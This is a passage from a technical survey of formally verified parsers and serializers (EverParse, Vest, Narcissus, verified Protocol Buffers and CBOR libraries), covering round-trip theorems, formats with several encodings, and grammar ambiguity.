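| TLS 1.0–1.3 | 1,601 | 69,534 | 46 min | 192,229 |
| Bitcoin blocks | 31 | 1,925 | 1 min 56 s | 1,344 |
| PKCS #1 signature payload | 117 | 4,452 | 2 min 14 s | 3,368 |

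LowParse itself has 32,210 lines, which F\* verifies in about three minutes. Translating the TLS code into C took another 25 minutes.

The PKCS #1 parser rejected every variant of Bleichenbacher's forgery that the team tried. Verifying a signature took as long as with the handwritten code in the library mbedTLS, because RSA arithmetic takes most of the time, but writing the payload was more than four times as fast.

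On 10,001 Bitcoin blocks, the validator processed about 30 times as much data per second as Bitcoin Core's parsing function. The comparison favors EverParse because Bitcoin Core also builds a data structure for later use. Ramananandro and colleagues do not claim that the comparison represents real use. Their description of Bitcoin leaves out Segregated Witness and sets limits that they estimated, such as 1,000 inputs per transaction. All the test blocks stayed within these limits, but a valid block might exceed them.

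With EverParse's slower functional parsers in place of its handwritten ones, miTLS, a verified TLS program in F\*, served 53.3 requests per second instead of 49.8. EverParse's C-like validators checked over 13 GB of recorded handshakes at 2,684 MB per second, faster than a program could allocate memory for the same messages and copy them. Neither test compares the TLS validators with a fast handwritten TLS parser in C.

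### 3D and the Windows kernel

QuackyDucky suits protocols in the style of TLS, but older formats are less regular. A TCP header contains a four-bit number that gives the header's length in units of four bytes, and the options fill the space between byte 20 and the end of the header. Linux code for reading these options was missing a bounds check for about twenty years, until 2019.

*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) presented 3D, a second input language for EverParse. It looks like C's type definitions with conditions attached. A programmer can require one field to be at most as large as another, or make the layout of later fields depend on earlier values. For TCP, four times the length field must be at least 20 and at most the size of the packet. F\* rejects conditions with unsafe arithmetic. For example, it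 accepts a condition on the difference b − a of two unsigned numbers only if the description has already required a ≤ b.

Every 3D type has three meanings: a set of messages, a mathematical parser and a validator in imperative code. The main theorem is that the parser is non-malleable and returns messages of the type, and that the validator agrees with the parser. For each type, 3D also records whether the parser has the strong prefix property, consumes all its input, or does neither.

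3D generates no serializers, so its theorem has no counterpart to the parse-after-serialize identity. Non-malleability alone does not make a format unambiguous. For example, the parser for two consecutive lists is non-malleable, but the bytes 01 02 could represent more than one pair of lists. Ordinary 3D arrays avoid this case because they always have a specified size in bytes.

An application usually needs some of the data, not just whether it is valid, so 3D allows *actions*, small pieces of code that run when a field has passed its check. For example, an action might copy a timestamp into a C structure. EverParse proves that actions are memory-safe and change only the variables the programmer has listed, but not that they copy the right field. The theorem about the parser therefore doesn't cover the structure that the rest of the program reads.

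The theorem does cover a danger that the two identities do not. If an operating system checks a length in a message held in memory that an attacker can still change, and then reads the length again to use it, the second value may differ. The proofs establish that validators from 3D read no byte twice, for every format.

By 2022, these validators had been in the Windows kernel for a year, mostly in the networking part of Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running virtual machines. They covered nearly 100 kinds of messages in four proprietary protocols and replaced handwritten parsers. The tools are public, but the Windows code and descriptions are not, so outside researchers cannot repeat this part of the work. A later project, *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), uses 3D to write access rules so that any request that parses is also authorized. It needs a separate verified program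 to prepare HTTP requests, because HTTP is a text protocol and 3D describes binary formats.

### Vest

Vest applies the same approach to Rust. Its users write format descriptions that look like Rust data types. A typical description has a type field t, a two-byte length l and a value v of l bytes, whose layout depends on t. Vest generates Rust types, a parser, a serializer and the proofs from the description.

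LowParse keeps a parser, its serializer and the theorems about them in separate functions. Vest puts them into one object, so combining two objects also combines their proofs. According to Cai and colleagues, Vest has 10 basic and 9 higher-order combinators for operations such as grouping bytes, repeating an item and choosing between formats. For the example above, Vest generates a pair whose second part depends on the first. The second part takes l bytes and chooses a layout by t.

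Both round-trip theorems in Vest's *properties.rs* have preconditions, which play the part of LowParse's side conditions:

- In a sequence, the first part must be *prefix-secure*, meaning that a successful parse gives the same result when more bytes follow the input.
- Items in a list that runs to the end of the input must be prefix-secure and consume at least one byte each. Lists of one and two empty items would otherwise both become the empty string.
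- When a parser tries two formats in order, they must be disjoint. The first could otherwise claim a string that the serializer wrote for the second.

Prefix security and the two identities together imply EverParse's strong prefix property. Prefix security concerns only longer inputs, whereas the strong prefix property also covers inputs cut off after the consumed bytes. Suppose a parser returns m after consuming n bytes of b. By the serialize-after-parse identity, s(m) is the first n bytes of b. By the parse-after-serialize identity, the parser returns m on those n bytes alone. Prefix security then gives the same result for every input that begins with those bytes.

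The byte-then-zero parser cannot be built with Vest's ordinary pair, because the pair returns both parts. Vest also has combinators that discard one part, such as a fixed marker at the start of a file. These can satisfy both theorems only if the discarded part has a single possible value, because the serializer must write that part without receiving its value as input.

### Vest's formats, speed and proof effort

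Cai and colleagues tested Vest on 1,000 Bitcoin blocks (about 670 MB), TLS 1.3 handshake messages from recorded connections to the 100 most visited websites, and 30 C programs compiled to WebAssembly. They report that Vest was at least as fast as the handwritten libraries Rust Bitcoin, Rustls and wasmparser.

WebAssembly fits this approach less well than the other two because its standard allows over-long encodings of integers. A Vest parser that returns plain integers and satisfies the serialize-after-parse identity can accept only one encoding of each number, so it must reject some valid files. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that many real formats allow several encodings of the same value, and are working on support for them.

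Vest's greatest advantage over EverParse is faster verification. Its generated parsers for all three formats verify within seconds, while Cai and colleagues put EverParse's time at several hours. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that Vest avoids passing functions as arguments, which would burden the solver with statements of the form "for all inputs". The published package lets others repeat Vest's measurement but omits EverParse's because it takes so long. The 2019 figure of 46 minutes was for all versions of TLS, and Vest's case study covers only one, but different test formats are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

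When verification takes seconds instead of an hour, it becomes an ordinary part of a programmer's work on a format description. Vest's own library consists of 477 items that Verus checks.

Cai and colleagues also claim to be the first to protect against basic side-channel attacks, such as learning secret data from a program's running time. Ramananandro and colleagues warned that EverParse's code could leak confidential data because it branches on the bytes it reads.

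### What each tool asks of its users

| | QuackyDucky | 3D | Vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | notation of TLS standards | C-like types with conditions | Rust-like types with conditions |
| Generated code | C for checking, reading and writing | C for checking, with the user's actions | Rust for parsing and serializing |
| Proofs about round trips | both identities | non-malleability of the parser | both identities |
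| Left to the user | missing tags of untagged unions | correctness of the actions | consistent lengths in messages |
| Outside its scope | formats with several encodings | recursive formats | recursive formats, bit fields, formats with several encodings |

A Vest message contains its length field, unlike a LowParse message. The theorems cover only messages whose length field matches the data, so a program has to ensure that they match before it calls the serializer. To exclude trailing bytes, the program has to compare the number of consumed bytes with the input's length or add a combinator that succeeds only at the end of the input.

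In a recursive format, a message can contain other messages in the same format, as when a list contains further lists. CBOR is recursive, and *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* presents PulseParse, a newer EverParse library for such formats. EverParse's home page, Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats*, now lists tools for CBOR alongside LowParse, QuackyDucky and 3D.

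Users of all three tools don't have to write proofs for a format that the existing combinators cover. A format that needs a new combinator takes more work. EverParse's team had to add one for Bitcoin's variable-length integers and another for DER lengths, and extending Vest requires a good knowledge of Verus. Fitting generated parsers into an existing program also takes work. To move miTLS to EverParse's types, Ramananandro and colleagues changed 38 files, adding 2,865 lines and deleting 3,266.

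Most of the remaining effort goes into writing the description. The 3D descriptions for Hyper-V are about 5,000 lines long, with 137 structures, 22 unions and 30 enumerations. *3DGen* (2024) reports that writing them took 18 months because the engineers had to discover the message formats before they could describe them.

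## What if one message has several valid encodings?

Vest has to reject some valid WebAssembly files because the standard allows several encodings of the same integer. Any tool that proves both identities has the same limitation, because the serialize-after-parse identity makes a parser non-malleable. If a format allows two encodings of one message, the serializer can produce only one of them, so a parser that satisfies the identity must reject at least one valid encoding.

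### Names in DNS and spaces in JSON

DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A DNS packet stores each piece of a name after a byte giving its length, and a zero byte ends the name, so example.com takes 13 bytes. The same name often occurs several times in a packet, and a sender may replace a later occurrence with a two-byte pointer to an earlier one. For example, C0 0C points to byte 12, where the first name in a packet normally begins. This compression is optional, so a packet that uses the pointer and one that repeats the full name are both valid encodings of the same message.

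JSON, a text format for exchanging data, allows spaces and line breaks between its symbols. The texts {"a":1} and { "a" : 1 } both describe an object whose member a has the value 1. The parsed object doesn't record the spaces, so a printer cannot restore them. In compression formats such as zlib, many compressed files also expand to the same data.

### What to require instead

One response is to accept only canonical encodings. Given a parser p and a serializer s that satisfy the parse-after-serialize identity, define a stricter parser:

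p′(b) = p(b) if p succeeds on b and s(p(b)) = b, and ⊥ otherwise.

The parser p′, which accepts b only if s(p(b)) = b, satisfies both identities. If p′(b) = m, then s(m) = b. Since p(s(m)) = m for every m, serializing the parsed message gives s(m) again, so p′ accepts s(m) and returns m. A program can run this check on each input, but it must then serialize every message it parses. *Meta-F\** (2018), a paper on proof automation in F\*, writes both identities into the types of its parser and serializer specifications, so F\* rejects a pair that violates either one. The check suits a format whose standard demands one encoding, such as DER. A DNS parser that used it would reject packets from any sender that compressed names differently from s.

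Another response keeps the tolerant parser and compares strings less strictly. The specification's author chooses an equivalence relation ≈ on strings and requires that if p(b) = m, then s(m) ≈ b. For JSON, two valid texts might count as equivalent if they are equal after deleting all white space outside quoted strings. The serializer may then drop a space but not a member of an object. The relation becomes part of the specification, and the author can choose it badly. If it treats all strings as equivalent, every serializer meets the requirement. If it ignores only white space, the requirement rules out any parser that reads 1 and 1.0 as the same number.

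A tester who doesn't want to define a relation can parse, serialize and parse again:

if p(b) = m, then p(s(m)) = m.

This is the previous requirement with b ≈ b′ defined as p(b) = p(b′), so the parser determines which differences matter. A parser that always drops the last member of an object could pass if the printer added a dummy member for it to drop, because the requirement compares only the members the parser kept. The requirement is also weaker than the parse-after-serialize identity, because it covers only messages that the parser can return. The parser q from the integer example, which accepts only single bytes below 128, satisfies it but fails on s(300).

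A specification for any of these formats can still require that serializing any value and parsing the result returns the original value, and some projects require nothing more. In LeanDY, Jeanteur and colleagues require only this property of each message format.

A format's designer can also make the sender's encoding choices part of the message. If a JSON message type recorded every space, both round-trip identities would hold again. But then `{"a":1}` and `{ "a" : 1 }` would be different messages, and a program that needs only the data would have to discard the spaces itself.

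### A format as a relation

*Narcissus* (Delaware, Suriyakarn and colleagues, 2019) is a framework for the proof assistant Rocq in which a user describes a format as a relation F, a set of pairs (m, b) where b is a valid encoding of m. One message may occur in many pairs. Narcissus derives a parser and a serializer from F, which the paper calls a decoder and an encoder.

Each function has its own correctness condition. Leaving aside formats with memory for now, the conditions are:

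- A serializer s is correct if s(m) = b implies (m, b) ∈ F, and s(m) = ⊥ implies that F contains no encoding of m.
- A parser p is correct if (m, b) ∈ F implies p(b) = m, and p(b) = m implies (m, b) ∈ F.

The serializer may fail because some messages have no encoding. A domain name with two consecutive dots, for example, has none in DNS.

Neither condition involves the other function. A correct parser therefore reads the output of every correct serializer, including ones other people wrote, and a programmer can replace the serializer without changing the proof about the parser.

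The round trips follow from the two conditions. If s(m) = b, then (m, b) ∈ F, so p(b) = m. Conversely, if p(b) = m, then (m, b) ∈ F, so s(m) succeeds and returns some b′ with (m, b′) ∈ F. The strings b and b′ may differ, but they encode the same message. If m has only one encoding, then b = b′ and the serialize-after-parse identity holds for m.

A format that has a correct parser is also unambiguous. If F contained both (m₁, b) and (m₂, b) with m₁ ≠ m₂, p(b) would have to equal both messages. Round-trip proofs about one parser and one serializer don't always establish that the format is unambiguous.

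Delaware and colleagues required the parser to return an error on every string outside the format. They considered letting it do anything on such strings, which would allow faster parsers that skip checksums. They decided against this because a mail server's parser could then turn malformed packets into the contents of other users' inboxes and still count as correct. Their framework can also derive more lenient parsers.

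The conditions do not prevent malleability when F itself allows several encodings. A program that hashes the bytes of a message still needs a canonical format or the run-time check above.

### One packet from a temperature sensor

The paper's running example is a packet that a sensor sends to a smart-home controller. One version has four parts: a station number in one byte, a reserved byte, the number of measurements in one byte, and the measurements in two bytes each. If station 5 has measured 300 and 301, its packet can be

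05 00 02 01 2C 01 2D.

The reserved byte may have any value, so 05 FF 02 01 2C 01 2D is equally valid, and each message has 256 encodings. The derived serializer always writes 00, and the derived parser accepts any value. A user describes the packet to Narcissus as a sequence of four formats, one for each part. Each applies to a field of the message or to a value computed from a field. For example, the format for the count writes the length of the list of measurements in eight bits, so the message type needs no count field. The user also states that a message has fewer than 256 measurements.

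In Rocq, a *tactic* is a program that constructs a proof. Narcissus has a tactic that constructs the parser and its correctness proof together. It looks for a proved rule that fits the first part of the format, applies it, and continues with the remaining parts. Along the way it collects facts about the message:

| Bytes | Step in the parser | New fact about the message |
|---|---|---|
| (before reading) | | it has fewer than 256 measurements |
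| 05 | read a byte w | the station number is w |
| 00 | skip a byte | none |
| 02 | read a byte n | it has n measurements |
| 01 2C 01 2D | read n two-byte numbers as a list l | the list of measurements is l |
| (end) | return station w with list l | no other message fits |

The rule for lists applies only if the collected facts determine the number of items. If the user leaves out the count, the search stops and displays the unsolved goal, which is to express the list's length in terms of the values already read. The user must also limit the list to fewer than 256 items, because the format would write a count of 256 as 00 and the parser would then read no measurements. Without this limit, the search stops at the goal that the list has fewer than 2⁸ items, so the user can see which condition is missing.

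The end-of-packet rule requires that exactly one message fits the facts and that the parser tests any fact it has not yet confirmed. When a format writes the same value twice, this test compares the two copies and rejects the packet if they differ.

A serializer is easier to derive because it usually has the same structure as the format. Where the format allows several alternatives, a rule needs a function that chooses one. A further step replaces single-bit operations with whole-byte operations, again with a proof that the result is the same.

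The search fails on some formats because no parser exists. Suppose a format for playing cards writes clubs as 11, diamonds as 0, hearts as 1 and spades as 10, and puts two cards next to each other. The string 110 then means both a club followed by a diamond and a heart followed by a spade. The tactics can also miss a parser that exists, so a failed search does not prove that a format is ambiguous. When they miss one, the user can complete the proof by hand, or extend Narcissus with a new format, its functions, their proofs and a tactic that applies them. Rocq checks the added proofs, so a faulty extension cannot make an incorrect parser pass as correct.

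### Checksums and pointers

The header of an IPv4 packet contains a checksum, a 16-bit number computed from the header's other fields. Narcissus has a combinator that takes formats for the parts before and after the checksum and inserts a number that makes the check succeed. The derived parser first runs a smaller parser to find how many bytes the checksum covers. It then tests the checksum and reads the fields only if the test succeeds. The rule for deriving this parser assumes that the message determines the length of each part and that each part consists of whole bytes.

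TCP and UDP checksums also cover data from the IP layer, outside the TCP or UDP part of the packet, so the team wrote a further extension to handle this.

The meaning of a DNS pointer such as C0 0C depends on what came earlier in the packet, so the specification has to track state. For such formats, each entry in the relation contains a message, a string, and the states before and after writing the string. In the paper's simplified version of DNS, the state maps each name to the position where it last occurred, and the format allows either the full name or a pointer to that position.

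The parser needs the reverse map, from positions to names. Delaware and colleagues therefore let the format and the parser keep different states, and the user defines when two states agree. A correct parser that starts in an agreeing state must return the right name and end in an agreeing state. The parser and the serializer can each use whatever data structure suits them. When a user joins two formats, the serializer for the first must also not leave a state in which the second has no valid encoding.

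Ethernet frames show how a standard can remove an ambiguity. One 16-bit field contains either the length of the data, up to 1,500 bytes, or a code for the protocol inside. Some codes could also be read as lengths until a 1997 revision of the standard required all codes to be above 1,535. Narcissus describes the field as a choice between two formats, which a parser can tell apart by comparing the number with these limits.

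### The internet protocols in MirageOS

Delaware and colleagues wrote formats for Ethernet, ARP, IPv4, TCP and UDP. Each format typically took 10 to 20 lines, plus another 10 to 20 for types and constants. They translated the derived functions into OCaml and installed them in MirageOS, a collection of OCaml libraries for building small, single-application operating systems. This took about 15 to 30 lines of connecting code per format.

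MirageOS's own tests revealed no fault in the derived functions, but the team had to adjust or disable some of the tests. One required packets with wrong checksums to parse.

To measure the slowdown, the team ran the MirageOS website on the modified system and loaded its pages in Firefox, repeating each measurement 250 times. They replaced one protocol's functions at a time. The added load time was below 1% on small pages and between 0.5% and 4% on large ones. On the site's blog page, which needs about 4.2 MB of data in 1,040 TCP segments, the reported increases were 3.6% for Ethernet, 1.0% for IPv4 and 2.8% for TCP. Some of the added time comes from the derived parsers testing checksums and other conditions that the old code did not test at that point. Converting between the two systems' data types also takes time.

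The proofs don't cover everything that ran in this experiment. Users have to trust the array library, a checksum function in native code, and the translation from Rocq to OCaml.

### Protocol Buffers

Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, allows infinitely many encodings of each message. An encoding is a sequence of keys and values, and each key contains a field number and a code for the kind of value. Suppose a timestamp has two fields, seconds and nanoseconds, with the values 1 and 10. All of these strings encode it:

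| String | Rule that allows it |
|---|---|
| 08 01 10 0A | each field is a key followed by a value |
| 10 0A 08 01 | fields may come in any order |
| 08 02 08 01 10 0A | a later value replaces an earlier one |
| 08 01 10 0A 18 07 | readers ignore fields that their schema doesn't contain |

A sender can also leave out a field that has its default value, or split a list into pieces. For example, in a field numbered 3, both 1A 03 01 02 03 and 18 01 1A 02 02 03 encode the list [1, 2, 3].

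*A Verified Protocol Buffer Compiler* (Ye and Delaware, 2019) formalizes a subset of the Protocol Buffers format in Rocq as a relation with two layers. The upper layer relates a message to sequences of field numbers and values. A sequence encodes a message m if we start with a message whose fields all have default values, update one field for each item in order, and end with m. Several sequences can encode the same message, but the lower layer relates each sequence to exactly one string of bytes.

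Their two theorems match Narcissus's conditions. The serializer writes only strings that the relation permits. The parser returns the right message on every permitted string and an error on all others. Narcissus searches for new functions and a new proof for each format, whereas these theorems cover every well-formed schema at once.

The relation must also exclude some plausible encodings. A sender may pack a list of numbers into one value, but not a list of strings, because a reader could not tell a packed list of strings from a single longer string.

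The lower layer permits one string per sequence, so over-long integers such as 81 00 fall outside the relation, and the verified parser must reject them. The proofs cannot show whether that choice matches Google's documentation. Ye and Delaware tested the formalization with the official conformance tests and also had their programs and Google's read and write the same address-book file.

In this model, messages have no place for unknown fields, so a program that reads a message and writes it again will lose them. The original and rewritten strings encode the same message under that program's schema, but a newer program whose schema contains the lost field would decode them to different messages. Whether two strings are equivalent therefore depends on the reader's schema. The same difficulty arises with unknown extensions in 5G messages.

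*VUPER* acknowledges that a relational specification better suits formats with several encodings, such as Protocol Buffers. It specifies its own parser with an extended form of the round-trip property, arguing that for a one-to-one format a relation would give an equivalent guarantee but require more proof.

### What a parser and a printer can promise each other

People write text with indentation, comments and optional parentheses, which parsed data usually omit. A printer therefore cannot guarantee that it will reproduce the user's text. It can guarantee that parsing its output gives back the original data, which is the parse-after-serialize identity.

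A printer can easily break the round-trip property. For example, (1 − 2) − 3 and 1 − (2 − 3) are stored as different trees, but a printer that never writes parentheses prints both as 1 − 2 − 3. That printer isn't injective, so no parser can recover both trees from its output. A better printer adds parentheses only in the second case. If a user writes them in the first case too, parsing and reprinting removes them but leaves the tree unchanged.

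Delaware and colleagues describe some work that starts from the grammar and some that starts from the printer. In 2013, Danielsson showed how to build printers for a given grammar whose output always parses back to the original value. In Matsuda and Wang's language FliPpr, the user writes a printer and adds notes on how to read less tidy input, and the system derives a grammar from the annotated printer. Boomerang, a language for converting text in both directions, was first designed on the assumption that each value had one canonical text. Its developers later relaxed this assumption with "quotient lenses".

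### Names that do not survive printing

The parser in *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) shows how much of the promise a proof may leave out. The paper presents a language in which software agents exchange messages and teach each other new message types. The messages are S-expressions, nested lists in parentheses, such as (tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm"). O'Connor formalized the language in about 5,400 lines of Lean with 176 theorems, partly with help from AI assistants.

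Only one of the round-trip theorems that the paper describes is general. It concerns *symbols*, the plain words in an S-expression such as tell, and it states that the parser recovers every "safe" symbol from its printed form. A symbol is safe if its name meets three conditions:

- It is not empty. An empty name prints as nothing, so the parser has nothing to read.
- It contains no delimiter. A space inside a name would split it into two symbols.
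- It does not look like an integer or a Boolean value. A symbol named 42 prints as 42, and the parser returns the number.

In the last case, the serializer is again not injective. It prints the symbol and the number as the same text, so no change to the parser can distinguish them. The language could add a quoting syntax for such symbols, or the message type could exclude them, as EverParse's types exclude lists that are too long for their length field.

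For everything else, O'Connor proved ten concrete round trips, covering a symbol, a positive and a negative integer, both Boolean values, a string, a keyword, and an empty, a flat and a nested list. A proof about one string doesn't extend to all strings, because a printer that doesn't escape quotation marks inside strings would still satisfy a theorem about a string that contains none.

The paper also proves that the message parser accepts exactly the messages in a grammar written in Lean, and argues that this removes any disagreement between the specification and the implementation. But that parser takes a tree as input, not text, so the theorem would still hold if the earlier step from text to tree misread every string.

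To sign or hash messages, CBCL uses the canonical form defined in RFC 9804. This form allows no optional white space and puts a length before each string, so `tell` becomes `4:tell`. Agents can write readable text with any spacing, because signatures cover the canonical form, where messages with the same structure have the same bytes.

### HTTP in front of EverParse

Since EverParse's 3D language cannot describe HTTP's text, *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* leaves EverParse unchanged and puts a preprocessor of 1,264 lines of F\* in front of it. Seven of its eight modules extract the path, method, login token and body from the HTTP request. The eighth adds the user's role, permissions and recent number of requests, which come from separate programs. F\* proves that the preprocessor is memory-safe, terminates and handles requests correctly for the part of the HTTP grammar it covers.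 The preprocessor outputs a block of data with fixed positions, from which the system builds the input for a 3D validator.

Several spellings of a path can refer to the same page, so web servers often normalize paths before comparing them. Attackers exploit differences in how programs do this. A 2025 flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls let attackers bypass the management interface's login because two layers of the interface normalized paths differently.

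The preprocessor does not normalize paths. It compares the bytes of each path with a fixed table and returns a "not found" error if there is no match. Two spellings of a path therefore count as different paths, and administrators who need both must list both and install the change as a firmware update. The table cannot contain patterns such as "every page under this address", so the team had to expand the 201 patterns in the access rules of OPNsense, an open-source firewall, into 420 separate paths.

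A short piece of C code, which remains unverified, copies the extracted fields and the access rules into the 75 bytes that the validator reads. If it copied a field to the wrong position, the validator's theorem would still hold, but the validator would base its decision on the wrong data. The code has no branches, which makes it easy to review, and the team checked it with 46 tests.

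## Can a format description be checked for ambiguity before any parser exists?

If a search in Narcissus fails, the format may or may not be ambiguous. A more direct tool would read the format description and report whether any string has two meanings. But no tool can always answer correctly for context-free grammars, the kind usually used to describe programming languages.

### Why no test works for every grammar

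A *context-free grammar* is a list of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols. A *parse tree* records how the rules produce a string, and the grammar is ambiguous if some string has two parse trees. Ambiguity is *undecidable* for context-free grammars, which means that no program can always finish and correctly determine whether a given grammar is ambiguous.

The proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. The puzzle gives a list of pairs of strings and asks for a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose left strings join up to the same text as their right strings. Suppose pair 1 is (a, ab) and pair 2 is (ba, a). The sequence 1, 2 is a solution, because a followed by ba and ab followed by a both give aba. Any such puzzle can be turned into a grammar:

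- S → L | R
- L → a L 1 | ba L 2 | a 1 | ba 2
- R → ab R 1 | a R 2 | ab 1 | a 2

L produces the left strings of a sequence, followed by the numbers of the pairs in reverse order, and R does the same for the right strings. The string aba21 has one tree through L and another through R. The numbers at the end determine every step inside L or R, so a string has two trees only if both symbols produce it. Such a string exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could tell whether any given grammar is ambiguous could therefore also tell whether any given Post puzzle has a solution.

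A program can check a grammar for ambiguity by trying all strings in order of length. If the grammar is ambiguous, the program will eventually find a string with two parse trees. If not, it will run forever unless the format has a maximum size, as the ClientHello message in TLS does. In that case only finitely many strings need checking, although there are far too many to check in practice.

A grammar can be ambiguous even if the format is not, because two parse trees can give the same message. If a grammar allows either grouping of 1 + 2 + 3 and the message is just the computed value, both trees give 6. With 1 − 2 − 3, the trees give −4 and 2, so the format is ambiguous too.

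### Grammars that a parser can read without guessing

Since ambiguity is undecidable, tools check a decidable property that guarantees a grammar is unambiguous. One such property is *LL(1)*. An LL(1) parser reads the input from left to right, builds the tree from the top, and chooses a rule for each symbol it expands by looking at only the next input symbol. A grammar is LL(1) if that input symbol never leaves more than one possible rule. For any two rules A → α and A → β, no string from α may start with the same symbol as a string from β. If α can produce the empty string, β must not, and no string from β may start with a symbol that can follow A.

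An *LR(1)* parser keeps a stack of the parts it has recognized. At each step it either moves the next input symbol onto the stack (a shift) or replaces the top entries with the symbol they form (a reduction). A grammar is LR(1) if the stack and the next input symbol always determine the next step. Donald Knuth introduced this class in 1965, and it includes every LL(1) grammar.

A grammar with either property is unambiguous. If a string had two parse trees, the parser would reach a point where the trees required different next steps, so the stack and the next symbol would not determine which step to take.

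The standard example of an ambiguous grammar is a conditional statement with an optional else. Let c stand for any condition and x for any simple statement:

- S → if c then S | if c then S else S | x

In "if a then if b then x else y", the else can belong to either if. When a is false, the program runs y under one reading and does nothing under the other. An LR(1) parser generator reports a conflict from the grammar rules alone. With "if c then if c then S" on the stack and else as the next symbol, the parser could either shift the else or first reduce the inner statement.

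The usual repair separates statements in which every if has an else (M) from the rest (U):

- S → M | U
- M → if c then M else M | x
- U → if c then S | if c then M else S

Only an M may stand between then and else, so each else belongs to the nearest if that can take it. The new grammar accepts the same texts and is LR(1). It is not LL(1), because M and U can both start with if. Adding a closing word gives an LL(1) grammar:

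- S → if c then S T | x
- T → end | else S end

This changes the format, since programmers now have to write the word "end". It resolves the ambiguity much as a length in front of a list does in a binary format.

These checks can raise false alarms. The grammar S → a S a | b S b | (nothing) produces the even-length palindromes over a and b. Each palindrome has exactly one parse tree, but no LR(1) parser can handle the grammar, because the parser would have to recognize the middle of the text before reading the second half.

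*Parsing expression grammars*, or PEGs, are unambiguous by definition. A PEG tries the alternatives in order and keeps the first that succeeds, so a string never has two parse trees. However, listing the alternatives in the wrong order can make one of them unreachable. If the rule for S lists "if c then S" before "if c then S else S", the PEG always accepts the shorter form and never reads an else.

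PEGs and context-free grammars do not describe the same sets of strings, so translating one into the other isn't always possible. *Separating Parsing Expression Grammars using Cell-Probe Lower Bounds* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a new separation between grammar classes. An AI tool wrote all the Lean proof scripts, and the authors checked that the formal statements match the paper's claims.

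### What a verified text parser proves

CompCert, the verified C compiler, at first had an unverified parser. Researchers who searched for bugs in C compilers found faults in an early version of CompCert only in the parser, according to Schaefer, Varner and colleagues (2025) in *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus*. CompCert's proof guaranteed that the parsed program was translated correctly, but not that it matched the source file. In 2012, Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy gave CompCert a verified LR(1) parser. They left the generator that builds the parser's tables unverified and instead proved the correctness of a validator that checks each generated table against the grammar.

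A proof about a text parser usually establishes soundness and completeness. A parser is *sound* if every tree it returns is valid for the input, and *complete* if it never rejects a string that has a valid tree.

Schaefer and colleagues define a parser using a second grammar that has no string in common with the original. The parser must return a tree in one of the two, so when it rejects a string, the tree in the second grammar proves that the string has no tree in the original. If a parser could instead return either a tree or nothing, a function that always returned nothing would meet the definition. For a deterministic automaton, a simple machine that reads one character at a time, the second grammar needs no separate construction because it consists of the runs that end in a rejecting state.

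Soundness comes from the type system of their language, which requires a program to use each input character exactly once and in order. A parser that skipped or swapped characters would fail type checking. The team built a prototype in the proof assistant Agda, with parsers for regular expressions and some LL(1) grammars.

An ambiguous grammar can still have a sound and complete parser. If a grammar can produce the letter a through either of two alternatives, a parser that always picks the first satisfies the definition. Schaefer and colleagues therefore treat unambiguity as a separate theorem. One of their lemmas shows that a grammar A is unambiguous if every tree of A can be converted into a tree of an unambiguous grammar B and back without losing anything.

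A stronger form of completeness makes a separate proof of unambiguity unnecessary. It requires the parser to return every tree that a string has, and a parser that returns at most one tree can do this only if no string has two. Narcissus requires the same of its parsers, which return messages instead of trees.

Verified parser projects differ in how much they prove. *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars* (Blaudeau and Shankar, 2020) proves that each parse is unique for a given PEG, which gives both soundness and completeness. The paper notes that TRX, an earlier verified PEG parser, had only a soundness proof. Lasser and colleagues verified an LL(1) parser generator in 2019, including the construction of the lookup table. Their later parser, CoStar, accepts a wider range of grammars and checks each input for ambiguity instead of ruling it out for the whole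 grammar.

Much of the proof work can go into analyzing the grammar. The proofs for *LL(1) Parsing with Derivatives and Zippers* (2019) take about 9,000 lines of Coq. About 7,000 of those lines concern basic properties of the grammar and how to compute them, and about 2,000 concern the parsing algorithm.

### One CBOR item, thousands of encodings

For binary data, the most complete work of this kind concerns CBOR and its schema language CDDL. A CBOR item can be an integer, a string, an array, a *map* from keys to values, or one of a few other types. Its first byte contains a three-bit type and a five-bit number. The five bits hold numbers up to 23 directly, while the values 24 to 27 mean that the number follows in the next one, two, four or eight bytes. The number 5 can therefore be encoded as 05, 18 05, 19 00 05, or one of two longer byte sequences.

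Map entries have no order, so a sender may write them in any sequence. The map {1: 2, 3: 4} can be encoded as A2 01 02 03 04 or A2 03 04 01 02. The entry count and each of the four numbers can also take five forms, so the map has at least 2 · 5⁵ = 6,250 encodings.

The CBOR standard defines a deterministic subset for applications that sign or hash data. Each number must take its shortest form, and map entries must be sorted by their keys' bytes. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* presents EverCBOR, a verified CBOR library with the first proof that this subset is canonical.

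The EverCBOR team defined a raw message type that records how many bytes each number took and the order of each map's entries. Each raw message has only one encoding because it contains all the sender's choices. The team also defined when two raw messages represent the same CBOR item, and proved that every valid raw message has exactly one equivalent in the deterministic subset. Shortening all the numbers and then sorting all the maps produces an equivalent, and it is the only one because any two equivalent messages in the subset are equal.

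Sorting also helps exclude duplicate keys. If a map contained the key 1 twice, one program might use the first value and another the second. In a sorted map, equal keys would be next to each other, so the validator only has to check that each key is greater than the one before.

The proof does not cover floating-point numbers, because F\* lacks support for them. It treats large integers as ordinary tagged byte strings. CBOR lets a sender use these strings for long integers, but they can also encode integers that already have a 64-bit form. An application that treats both encodings as the same number would need a further rule to keep its format canonical.

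### Nested data without a growing stack

Arrays and maps can contain other arrays and maps. The obvious parser calls itself for each nested item, and each call uses memory on the stack. An attacker can fill the stack by sending a long run of the byte 81, which starts an array with one item.

EverCBOR's validator uses a loop and a counter instead. The counter holds the number of items still to come and starts at 1. For each item, the validator subtracts 1 and adds the number of items inside it. On [[1, 2], 3], it does this:

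| Byte | Meaning | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | array of two items | 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 |
| 82 | array of two items | 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 01 | the number 1 | 2 |
| 02 | the number 2 | 1 |
| 03 | the number 3 | 0 |

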